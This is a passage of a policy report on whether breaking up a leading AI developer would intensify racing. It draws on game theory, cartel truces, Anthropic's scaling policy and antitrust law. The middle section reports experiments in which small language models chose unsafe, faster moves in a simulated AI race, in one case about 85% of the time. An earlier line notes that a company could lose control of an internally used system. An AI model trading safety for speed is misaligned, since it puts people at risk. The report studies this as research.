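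With the same invented numbers, pacing can continue despite a delay of up to about two months if the annual chance of disaster is 2.6%, about eleven months if it is 3%, and nearly five years if it is 5%. Above 10%, pacing can continue despite any delay. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when firms believe the danger is modest.

This version of the model probably understates the problem, because it assumes that an AI system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. A company could lose control of a system it uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and track its internal progress. After a break-up, each successor would know exactly what the other started with, but that knowledge would be outdated after the next training run.

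### Releasing first or letting a rival go first

A lead also affects when a company releases a model, because two evenly matched successor companies cannot both release first. Besides the feedback loops through users' data and AI-assisted research, Choi and colleagues describe another advantage of going first: customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits.

A premature release is generally more likely when two companies have similar technology, as the previous section explained. For example, suppose the market is worth 100, and a company that releases first keeps 70 of it instead of 50. The extra 20 matters only if both products turn out to be safe, since otherwise at least one company has to withdraw. If each product has a 50% chance of being safe and the two chances are independent, both are safe a quarter of the time, so releasing first is worth an expected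 5. If the products are identical, both are safe half the time, so releasing first is worth an expected 10.

The successors of an AI developer would have very similar technology because they would begin with the same model and training methods, though this is an inference and not a result in Choi and colleagues' paper. A break-up would therefore remove the lead that let the parent company take its time, and create two companies with unusually strong reasons to release early.

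The pressure to release early depends on how dangerous the companies think the technology is. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, competition causes premature releases when the technology is fairly likely to be safe. At higher levels of risk, companies may hold back too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release. When the risk is higher still, neither company releases early, with or without competition.

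Fudenberg and Koh also found that racing is hardest to prevent when firms think the risk is low. Both results are about perceived risk, so they are little reassurance if firms underestimate the danger.

Better testing does not always solve this. If a company learns more from its own tests than from watching a rival's release, the rival's release gives it more reason to release early too, because by waiting it would lose market share and learn little. Choi and colleagues recommend weakening first-mover advantages and making competing systems less alike, but a break-up would at first make them more alike.

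### Race games with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people take more risks when they are behind. They recruited 471 people online and paired them to play a game in which unsafe moves are faster than safe ones but can make the winner lose everything. Pham and colleagues later gave the same game to language models.

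Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A winner who had made unsafe moves in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing everything, depending on the group.

The predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players made about as many unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their appetite for gambling in a separate task did not predict how they played. (Players did take more risks in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.)

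The finding in the paper's title is fragile and comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. When both players had just chosen the safe move, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (barely significant, p = 0.048) and by about a fifth in another (not significant, p = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe move, being ahead was instead associated with more unsafe play. Simpler versions that did not separate these situations showed no sign that leaders were more careful.

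The opponent's last move was a much better predictor of unsafe play. The odds that a player would play unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, and more than twice as high in the simpler versions. These associations may not be causal. But if companies behave similarly, one careless successor could make the other careless, regardless of which is ahead.

The rules also give players who are behind an unusual reason to be reckless. Only the winner, or players who tie for first, can suffer the setback, so a player who is sure to lose can play unsafe without risking it. In a real AI race, a global catastrophe would also harm the developer in last place.

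Pham and colleagues ran races among three to five language models and compared how the models behaved when leading and when trailing. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it made unsafe moves more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Another small model, GPT-5.4-nano, made unsafe moves about 85% of the time in every position.

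An effect that reverses when the prompt changes is weak evidence about how companies would behave. Some models may also have failed to identify their position, since a different small model correctly identified the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

None of these experiments can show what a real company would do with a year's lead, because players could not use a lead to make their product safer. The researchers also did not assign leads at random. Players who were ahead had often got there by making unsafe moves, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits of the players who got ahead.

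### What Anthropic promised to do with a lead

Anthropic's written policy is more direct evidence, because some of the company's promises to delay depend on its lead. Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. That promise did not depend on what competitors were doing.

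Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced it with narrower commitments. The first applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

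The second commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.

Anthropic's stated reason for easing its safety restrictions is close to the theory of racing. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

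If a court split Anthropic while it held such a lead, and both successors kept the policy, each would have a competitor with the same model, so the first commitment would lapse for both on the day of the split. The second commitment might then apply if each company could show the other that its precautions were strong. But if one relaxed its precautions, the other would no longer have to delay.

The change in February may be smaller than it looks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the condition about a lead, but adds that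 the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic has since shown some restraint without an obvious lead. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to strengthen safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic's best public model was roughly level with OpenAI's at the time.

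This is weak evidence against the idea that only a dominant developer can risk waiting. Anthropic may have been further ahead with models it had not released. The pause also applied to general release, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and a company can hold back a release while its research continues at full speed. A six-week delay is also much easier to accept than the year or more that a serious safety problem might require.

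In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also concedes, against that interest, that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If he is right, the lead that gives a developer time to spend on safety also speeds up its rivals.

### Foreign and open-weight rivals

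A US court can break up an American company but not a Chinese one, so many people fear that a break-up would use up time the leading American developer could have spent on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called building AI too fast reckless, but warned that not building it might leave AI to authoritarian powers.

The leading developer can delay without losing first place only for as long as its lead over its closest rival. If the leading American company is twelve months ahead of its domestic rivals and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer, it can delay for up to six months. If it is then split into two equally advanced companies, neither can delay without falling behind the other. Both are still six months ahead of the Chinese developer, but neither can use that lead unless the other delays too.

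The two successors could use the lead for testing if a law required both to test for the same length of time. But their lead might be less than six months, because each would have fewer chips. If halving the chips delayed each successor by about four months, as Gan's formulas suggest, their lead over a foreign rival that kept to its old schedule would shrink to about two months.

That estimate could be too high. Followers learn a lot from the leader's products and published methods, so a slower leader would probably slow them too.

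The American lead would depend much less on one company if several were near the frontier, as they are in December 2026. If a court split one of three roughly equal American developers, the other two would keep their chips and their lead over China. A break-up would reduce the American lead most if a single American company were far ahead of its domestic and foreign rivals, which is also when a government is most likely to want a break-up.

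Open-weight models also limit the value of a lead. Raschka found that they trail by about three months, so if a developer withholds a dangerous capability for longer than that, a similar capability may appear in a model that nobody can recall. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about half of that gap.

Whether these losses matter depends on how much time safety work needs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland thinks Amodei implies that a slowdown within the United States could be enough, though Amodei does not say so outright and also calls for coordination with China.

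If Lifland is right, even an American leader that stayed whole would not have enough time, so preserving its lead is a weak reason to oppose a break-up. In that case, an international agreement would matter far more. But if a few months of extra testing would prevent most of the danger, the lead is valuable, and breaking up the developer that holds it could be a serious mistake.

A lead has some value even on Lifland's view. His first choice is to pause AI research soon and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused and was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. That pace would depend on the size of the American lead and on whether all the American companies could be made to go slowly.

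## Whether agreements to slow down survive a break-up

For the United States to keep to Lifland's slow pace, every leading American company would have to hold back, which requires either a law or an agreement among them. A dominant developer's managers could order it to slow down. If a court split the company, its successors would have to negotiate a slowdown with each other, and no court would enforce their agreement.

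### Why bosses who expect to be removed break the peace

*The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) models cartels that compete for smuggling routes year after year. As in the contest described earlier, a cartel's share of the routes equals its share of total spending on fighting. Because the competition repeats, the cartels can agree not to fight and return to war if one cheats.

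Suppose two cartels compete for routes that earn 100 a year. Each earns 50 a year if they stay at peace, but only 25 if they are at war, because each then spends 25 on fighting. A cartel that attacks while its rival is unprepared takes nearly all of the 100 for one year, then earns 25 a year in the war that follows.

In the earlier example, a gang boss pursued by the police does better by attacking if he does not expect to last long. Castillo and Kronick write the weight he gives to next year as β = δp, where δ is the present value of 1 earned next year and p is his chance of still being in charge by then. If δ is 0.95 and p is 90%, peace is worth 345 to him and an attack 247. If the government starts hunting cartel bosses and p falls to 65%, peace is worth 131 and an attack 140, so he attacks.

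In an appendix, Castillo and Kronick show that n cartels can keep the peace only if β is at least n/(n + 1), assuming that cheating leads to ordinary war. The threshold is 0.67 for two cartels, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four. It rises because each cartel has a smaller share to lose, while an attacker can still take everything. If p is 75% in the example, β is about 0.71, so two cartels could keep the peace but three could not. This result needs more assumptions than the one about impatience. The model also holds the number of cartels fixed, so it leaves out the case where removing a boss splits his cartel.

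That condition does not depend on how much the routes are worth. If the routes doubled in value, peace and attack would both be worth twice as much, and patient bosses would still choose peace. Once peace has failed, though, bosses spend more on gunmen when the routes are more valuable. Castillo and Kronick think this explains why drug seizures, which can raise traffickers' profits, seem to have increased violence in Mexico after 2006 but not before. If AI developers are similar, a growing market would not necessarily end an agreement among them, but it would make the race fiercer if the agreement collapsed.

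Much of this is untested. If impatience matters, merely publishing a most-wanted list could start fights, and violence should rise even in the territory of cartels that the government has left alone. The Mexican studies described earlier mostly compared places linked to a captured leader with other places, so they would miss a rise that happened everywhere at once. Castillo and Kronick concede that there may be too few cases to rigorously distinguish their explanation from succession fights and attacks by rivals.

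### What a gang truce cost Salvadoran shoppers

In 2012 El Salvador's government negotiated a truce between MS-13 and Barrio 18, two gangs responsible for much of the country's violence as they fought for territory in which to extort businesses. The homicide rate fell by more than half within a month. The government called off the truce in June 2013 and later returned to confronting the gangs. Violence rose again, and in 2015 the country had the highest murder rate in the world, at 103 per 100,000 people.

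In March 2016 the gangs' leaders announced a new pact they had negotiated without the government. Each gang would stay out of the other's territory, and a committee of 12 would settle disputes. Over the next three months the homicide rate fell by nearly half, and it stayed near that level through 2019.

*Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) measures what happened to extortion, using records of more than 50,000 payments to gangs by drivers for a large distributor of groceries, medicines and other goods. Before delivering in gang territory, a driver would stop to meet a gang member and phone the company's security team, which confirmed the amount and wrote it down. The average payment was about $8.

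The researchers compared contested municipalities, where the two gangs had been competing, with municipalities where one gang had committed nearly all the gang killings. The pact should have changed little in the second group, because the dominant gang had no rival there to make peace with. After the pact, payments rose by 20 to 25% in the formerly contested municipalities relative to the others, and by 35% in the more developed ones.

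The distributor passed much of the increase on to shops, and retail prices of medicines rose by 8%. Hospital visits rose by 9% for chronic illnesses that might get worse when patients skip their medicine.

Brown and colleagues think peace let the gangs concentrate on extortion. Fighting a rival and collecting money require the same people, and doing both at once is dangerous.

The evidence on extortion is good because it comes from a company's own records, though it covers only one company. The evidence on killings is weaker. They fell by nearly half, but that is a before-and-after comparison for the whole country, and the government was also considering tougher measures against the gangs, which may also have reduced killings. If the pact caused the fall, it saved roughly 3,000 lives a year, and most Salvadorans would probably have accepted more expensive medicine in return, though nobody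 consulted them. Brown and colleagues also warn that the extra money may help the gangs entrench themselves.

The government's tougher measures may even have prompted the pact. That would conflict with a simple reading of Castillo and Kronick, in which pressure on gang leaders makes peace harder. The two are compatible if the gangs thought that avoiding violence would spare them, as in Lessing's argument for conditional enforcement.

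### The dispute over pacing in 2026

An agreement to slow AI development could likewise reduce the danger while leaving customers worse off in some way. In 2026 the leading developers came close enough to such an agreement that some of their customers sued them over it.

By June, Anthropic had published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

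On 12 September, Amodei called for cooperation across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the discussions or at least allowed them, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

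Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Senators had meanwhile sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, Gold (2026) reported on 17 September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

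The next day, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

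The public statements in those news reports express enthusiasm for slowing down but don't commit anyone to it, and they set no speed limit or date. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may matter more, depending on what the work was. The court does not appear to have ruled in the case by early December.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board are to review the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and places no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

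The companies were also seeking a much broader exemption than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for creating barriers to keep competitors out. By early October, the administration had endorsed safety controls but disparaged the companies' request for permission to slow down together.

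### Why an agreed pause might be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead thinks a court could well see a joint pause as a limit on output.

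A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it, notify one another when a model fails a safety test, let someone verify that they have stopped, and punish any company that has not. But each of these features makes the legal problem worse, because a plaintiff could use it to prove that an agreement exists. If each company instead decided for itself whether to pause, there would be no agreement to prosecute, but the companies would have much less reason to expect one another to stop.

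Even under the rule of reason, safety might be a poor defence. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might treat AI differently because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the developers' customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages without knowing how a court would rule.

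Some cooperation carries much less risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety tests, reports of accidents and near misses, and shared computing power for safety work, none of which requires anyone to slow releases. US law already gives joint research ventures some protection, but *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that this protection excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before carrying it out.

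Fear of antitrust law may already have limited smaller forms of cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that worry about regulators is one possible reason, though companies have other reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

### What one developer achieves by slowing down alone

If antitrust law rules out an agreement, a developer can still slow down on its own. Gan estimates how much that would achieve in the model described earlier, in which three racing developers each spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

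| Research share adopted | Rivals' research share if one developer adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if one adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if all three must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The share in the top row would be best for the three developers jointly. If only one developer adopts it, the risk falls by 18 points, compared with 69 under a rule binding all three. By Gan's unrounded figures, the first reduction is 27% of the second.

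Most of the shortfall arises because each developer produces a third of the industry's hazard, so one that nearly stops its research does not directly reduce the other two-thirds. Under Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 61% if the rivals did not react, and their slight slowdown lowers it to 57%. They do not slow further because they are still racing each other for the prize.

When one developer slows down, its rivals may not follow. They have a reason to, because each now has a better chance of winning and so more to lose in a catastrophe. But a head start also becomes more valuable, because the race is now closer to an even contest between two developers. Gan finds that when N evenly matched developers are racing and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With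 two developers, that is always true. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times that business, and with four, more than eight times. So a break-up that turned three developers into four would make the others less likely to slow down when one did.

Gan's low expectations of the White House accord follow from the same model. If all the developers slowed to the jointly optimal speed, any one of them would gain by speeding up again, so even a voluntary promise to go slowly would not last, and the accord contains no such promise. Its audits might still help by making safety research more productive. If the research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but the developers would respond by speeding up, which would raise the risk to 66%.

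These numbers have all the weaknesses of Gan's other results, and the model also leaves out persuasion. A company that stops and publishes its reasons might convince a regulator or a rival's board that the danger is real, in which case its restraint would reduce the hazard by more than its own share.

### What a split would do to an agreement

When a true monopolist is broken up, the most important change is legal. A single company can tell all its research teams to stop for six months without making an agreement with a competitor. If a court splits that company in two, the same pause requires an agreement between competitors, which may be illegal *per se*. The court would also have ordered the split to make the successors compete, so the same judge seems unlikely to welcome a plan for them to pause their research.

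If several developers already have an agreement, splitting one of them adds a party. Going from three companies to four doubles the number of pairs that must check on each other, from three to six. A shared auditor would reduce this burden but would still have another set of data centres to inspect. In Castillo and Kronick's model, the patience needed to keep the peace rises from 0.75 with three parties to 0.80 with four.

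Those thresholds are probably too strict for AI. A cartel that attacks an unprepared rival takes everything at once, while a developer that secretly resumes research gets a head start of some months and raises its own risk of being destroyed in a catastrophe. A successor with half its parent's chips would also gain ground more slowly if it cheated, giving the others more time to notice. Splitting the largest member of a pact could therefore make cheating more likely but less dangerous.

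Castillo and Kronick's other variable, the leader's expected time in charge, may matter before a split happens. Suppose a judge orders a break-up that will take effect in 18 months. The chief executive may not run either successor, and so has less reason to protect an agreement whose benefits arrive in three years. Launching a new model now might improve the chief executive's chances of running one of them. A cartel boss who expects to be killed has a much shorter horizon than an executive, who usually keeps shares in the business after leaving. The company also still has a board and shareholders with reason to consider later years.

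Castillo Quintana's *What reduces drug-trafficking-related violence?* gives another reason to worry about the interval before a break-up takes effect. In its model of the drug trade, legalisation eventually reduces violence because it shrinks traffickers' profits. But the incentive to fight is strongest between the announcement of legalisation and the date it takes effect, because traffickers find it harder to share a shrinking income peacefully. A developer awaiting a break-up might also expect its best years to be ending. This is an analogy from a theoretical model, without data on companies, but it suggests that a quick break-up would be safer than a long one. Antitrust cases are rarely quick. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company split in 1984.

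A government could also use the threat of a break-up to hold an agreement together, by threatening to split whichever developer broke a joint pause. Castillo and Kronick's model supports a similar policy for drug cartels, Lessing's view that the state should single out whichever cartel breaks the peace. The government would have to be able to tell who cheated, and developers would have to believe that they would not be broken up if they complied. A lawsuit based on a company's size gives no such assurance, because complying with the pause would not make the company smaller.

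### The case against a pact among giants

Many people think the companies should not have such an agreement in the first place. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (one of the two federal antitrust agencies), has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

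The gangs' pact in El Salvador partly supports this suspicion. It probably reduced killings, but the gangs also used it to take more money from people outside it. Developers could profit from an agreement in the same way even if they were sincerely concerned about safety. A joint pause would keep today's leaders ahead and spare them the expense of the next model, and it could shut out newcomers if the members also wrote the safety standards.

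The parallel is weaker on prices. A Salvadoran distributor could not choose which gang to pay, because each gang controlled its own territory before and after the pact. AI customers can switch developers, and could still do so during a pause in research. In Gan's model, a common rule frees nearly half of each developer's computing power, and all of the freed power goes to serving customers. That should make existing AI models cheaper if the companies still compete on price, but Gan's model does not include prices, so it cannot be used to check this. Gan suggests that the law should distinguish agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. An agreement about pace alone would still deprive customers of a better model next year, which is the loss the plaintiffs in California claim.

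A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid much of this. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. A law could cover companies that had refused to join a pact and companies founded after it was signed, and it would not depend on the industry staying small. In Gan's model, a common rule produces the same speed and the same 6% risk with two developers as with ten, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds a fixed hazard of its own, the risk with four developers at that speed would be about 8%.

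The number of developers would still affect enforcement. A developer that secretly broke the law would gain the same head start as one that broke a pact, and inspectors would have more sites to visit after a break-up. But inspectors could demand records, and the government could fine a company that refused.

If Congress is likely to pass such a law soon, protecting voluntary agreements is a weak reason to oppose a break-up. Without the law, a pact among a few companies may be the only way to slow several of them at once, and a break-up would make that pact harder to reach and to keep. This may not matter much today, since the companies' lawyers may already be advising them not to sign a pact. If Congress ever granted an antitrust exemption for one, splitting up its members would do more damage than it would now.

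## What the successor companies would inherit

A break-up would make a pact harder to keep, but the successor companies might have less to fight over than criminal groups do. Nobody has legal title to a smuggling route, so when a cartel weakens, the route goes to whoever can hold it. No court protected even the territories that Félix Gallardo assigned to his associates. A judge who splits a company can decide who owns every building and bank account, and neither successor can take the other's share by force.

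Some of the most valuable things in an AI company, however, are not a judge's to give.

### Model weights and chips

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, stored as computer files. A court can order the parent company to give each successor a copy, and neither loses anything when the other has one. The same is true of training code, data and research records. The successors would therefore have no reason to fight over the weights, as two cartels might over a port that they cannot copy.

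Giving each successor a copy of the parent's weights would increase the risk of theft. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of having its weights stolen. Two companies that each run that risk independently have a 9.75% chance of at least one theft. Each successor would also start with only part of the parent's security staff. A court could attach conditions to the copies. Judge Amit Mehta did something similar in the Google search case, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and had a committee of experts recommend security standards for them.

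Inherited weights also go out of date. If training costs keep halving every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib's figures suggest, a model equal to the inherited one will cost an eighth as much to train two years later. By then, a successor's position will depend mostly on whether it can train a better model.

The successors would need chips, which a court would have to divide. The court could count them easily, but the largest training runs need many chips working together, and half of a large data centre cannot do the same job as the whole. If the parent has one exceptional site, either one successor would get it or the two would have to share it. The court would also have to assign contracts for electricity and for chips that the parent has ordered but not received. After that, the successors would have little left to dispute, though each would be slower than the parent and would want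 more chips as soon as it could get them.

### Staff, customers and money

A court cannot make researchers stay at the successor company it assigns them to. California, where several leading developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Google lost a group of senior researchers in August 2026 without any break-up. According to Fortune (2026), its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) names three other prominent Google researchers who joined him, and reports that Google will invest in the company and provide its cloud computing. A break-up order would give every researcher at the parent company a reason to consider leaving at the same time.

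Hiring each other's staff is therefore the closest the successors can come to getting around the division of assets. Many researchers want to work on the best model, so they will tend to join whichever company seems likely to build it. An impressive release in the first few months could win one successor people whom the other cannot replace. A court could forbid the successors from hiring each other's staff for a year, but other developers could still hire them, and the rule would hurt employees who had done nothing wrong.

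Customers are almost as hard to assign. A court can transfer a business contract from the parent to one successor, but someone with a monthly subscription can switch in minutes. Only one successor can keep a famous product name, and the other will have to win its users back from a company selling nearly the same model. If customers are reluctant to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits, as Choi and colleagues suggest, the first months after the breakup matter even more. A court could reduce that reluctance by letting customers take their saved history to either company.

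A break-up order could also divide the products, giving the consumer chatbot to one successor and the business customers to the other, and bar each from entering the other's market. The successors would then have much less to race for. But each customer could buy from only one of them, which would defeat the usual purpose of an antitrust break-up.

Cash is the easiest asset to divide, but it may not last long. A developer that spends more than it earns has to raise more money. The two successors would be asking the same investors for it with almost the same technology to offer, and those investors would want to know which company was ahead.

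### Whether safety oversight survives

Each successor can have its own board and a copy of the parent's safety policy, but the authority behind the policy is harder to copy. A head of safety can delay a release only if the chief executive or the board will back the decision, and earning their confidence may have taken years. After a split, one successor gets the head of safety and the other has to promote or hire somebody new.

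Small expert teams are also difficult to divide. Suppose the parent has six people who test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and only two of them can design new tests. If each successor gets one of those two, a single resignation could leave a company unable to test its next model properly. If both go to the same company, the other starts with no one who can design new tests.

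A successor company's new chief executive might keep the safety team but overrule it because a rival has the same model. That is likelier than product managers pushing unsafe releases because nobody senior can stop them. Calderón and colleagues suggested that local cartel cells in Mexico turned to kidnapping and extortion after losing a boss who had restrained them, but the comparison is weak because a successor company would always have senior managers and its staff would still be subject to the law.

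### A planned split: the Bell System

The break-up of the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, shows what a court can do when it has time to plan. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) describes a company with more than a million employees and over 85% of the country's local telephone service. The government sued in November 1974, alleging that AT&T used its control of local lines to keep out rival long-distance companies and equipment makers. The trial began in 1981. AT&T settled on 8 January 1982, and the split took effect on 1 January 1984.

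After the breakup, AT&T kept its long-distance business, equipment factories and research arm, Bell Laboratories. Its local telephone business went to seven regional companies, which had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment. These companies competed with each other for few customers, because each served its own part of the country over lines that ran to particular houses.

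The regional companies also jointly owned a research and engineering organisation, Bellcore, and the settlement required them to maintain a single point of contact for national security emergencies. A court that split an AI developer could likewise require the successors to fund a shared safety laboratory. This would keep scarce safety experts together, though each company would press the laboratory to approve its own model first.

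Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the break-up's effect on innovation by comparing patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed about 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict, with an error range of 7% to 31%. Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase, and about half of it came from firms that already had patents in closely related technology.

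Bell's own patenting fell by about 24% relative to a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. But its successors filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year than a similar comparison predicted, against an earlier average of 42 a year. These single-company estimates are less secure than the industry-wide one. The comparison companies had upheavals of their own, and the government dropped a long-running antitrust case against IBM the same day it announced the AT&T settlement.

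One explanation for the increase is that a monopolist has little reason to invent things that would hurt its existing business. A Bell engineer developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's management kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if someone might record them. A dominant AI developer might also hold back a model to protect its existing business. The delay would give safety researchers more time, even if nobody intended it to, but a break-up would remove that reason for delay.

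The 19% increase in patents was welcome in telephones, but a similar increase in frontier AI could mean that the industry as a whole had sped up even though the successors had slowed down. Patents do not show how much of the new work went into safety, so we cannot tell from the study whether the extra innovation would be dangerous.

The Bell settlement is evidence about a break-up that separated a bottleneck, the local lines, from the businesses that depended on it, rather than one that created two companies competing for the same customers. Watzinger and Schnitzer point to the 1952 break-up of IG Farben, the German chemical company, as an example of a split into competitors.

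### What the cut separates

Separating a developer from its cloud or chip supplier does not directly add a competitor at the frontier the way splitting the developer in two does. It resembles the Bell settlement much more closely, because computing power is the bottleneck that all developers depend on.

Such a separation would often mean cancelling agreements, because many developers do not belong to their suppliers. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped the ties among 25 companies in the AI supply chain and found that most links between AI developers and cloud companies were strategic partnerships. Microsoft, for instance, built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. The developer gets chips and money from such a deal, and the cloud company gets AI for its products.

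A cloud company with no stake in any developer would have more reason to sell to all of them. New developers could then enter, much as equipment makers did after 1984, when the regional telephone companies became free to buy from anyone. The Bell System bought 92% of its equipment from its own factories in 1982, and by 1986 that share had fallen to 58%. Cheaper access to chips could increase racing a few years later. But existing developers would lose rich backers, which might slow them down.

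Separation might also make developers easier to monitor, and Aguirre suggests it could help with reporting by third parties. A cloud company that does not own a developer has less reason to hide a large training run from a regulator, although it would still not want to lose a large customer. Aguirre leaves open whether such separations would slow AI development or speed it up.

### Google DeepMind, with and without Google

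Google DeepMind is the standard example of separating a developer from its parent. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and no competition authority examined the purchase at the time. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?* (Hillebrandt, 2024) called on regulators to review it.

One argument for a separation is that it would free DeepMind from Google's pressure to release products. DeepMind would also lose Google's money and chips, so it could not build larger models as quickly. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, in April 2023, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that combining the teams with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (quoted in Colbourn, 2023, *Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain*). If Pichai was right, separating DeepMind from Google should slow that progress.

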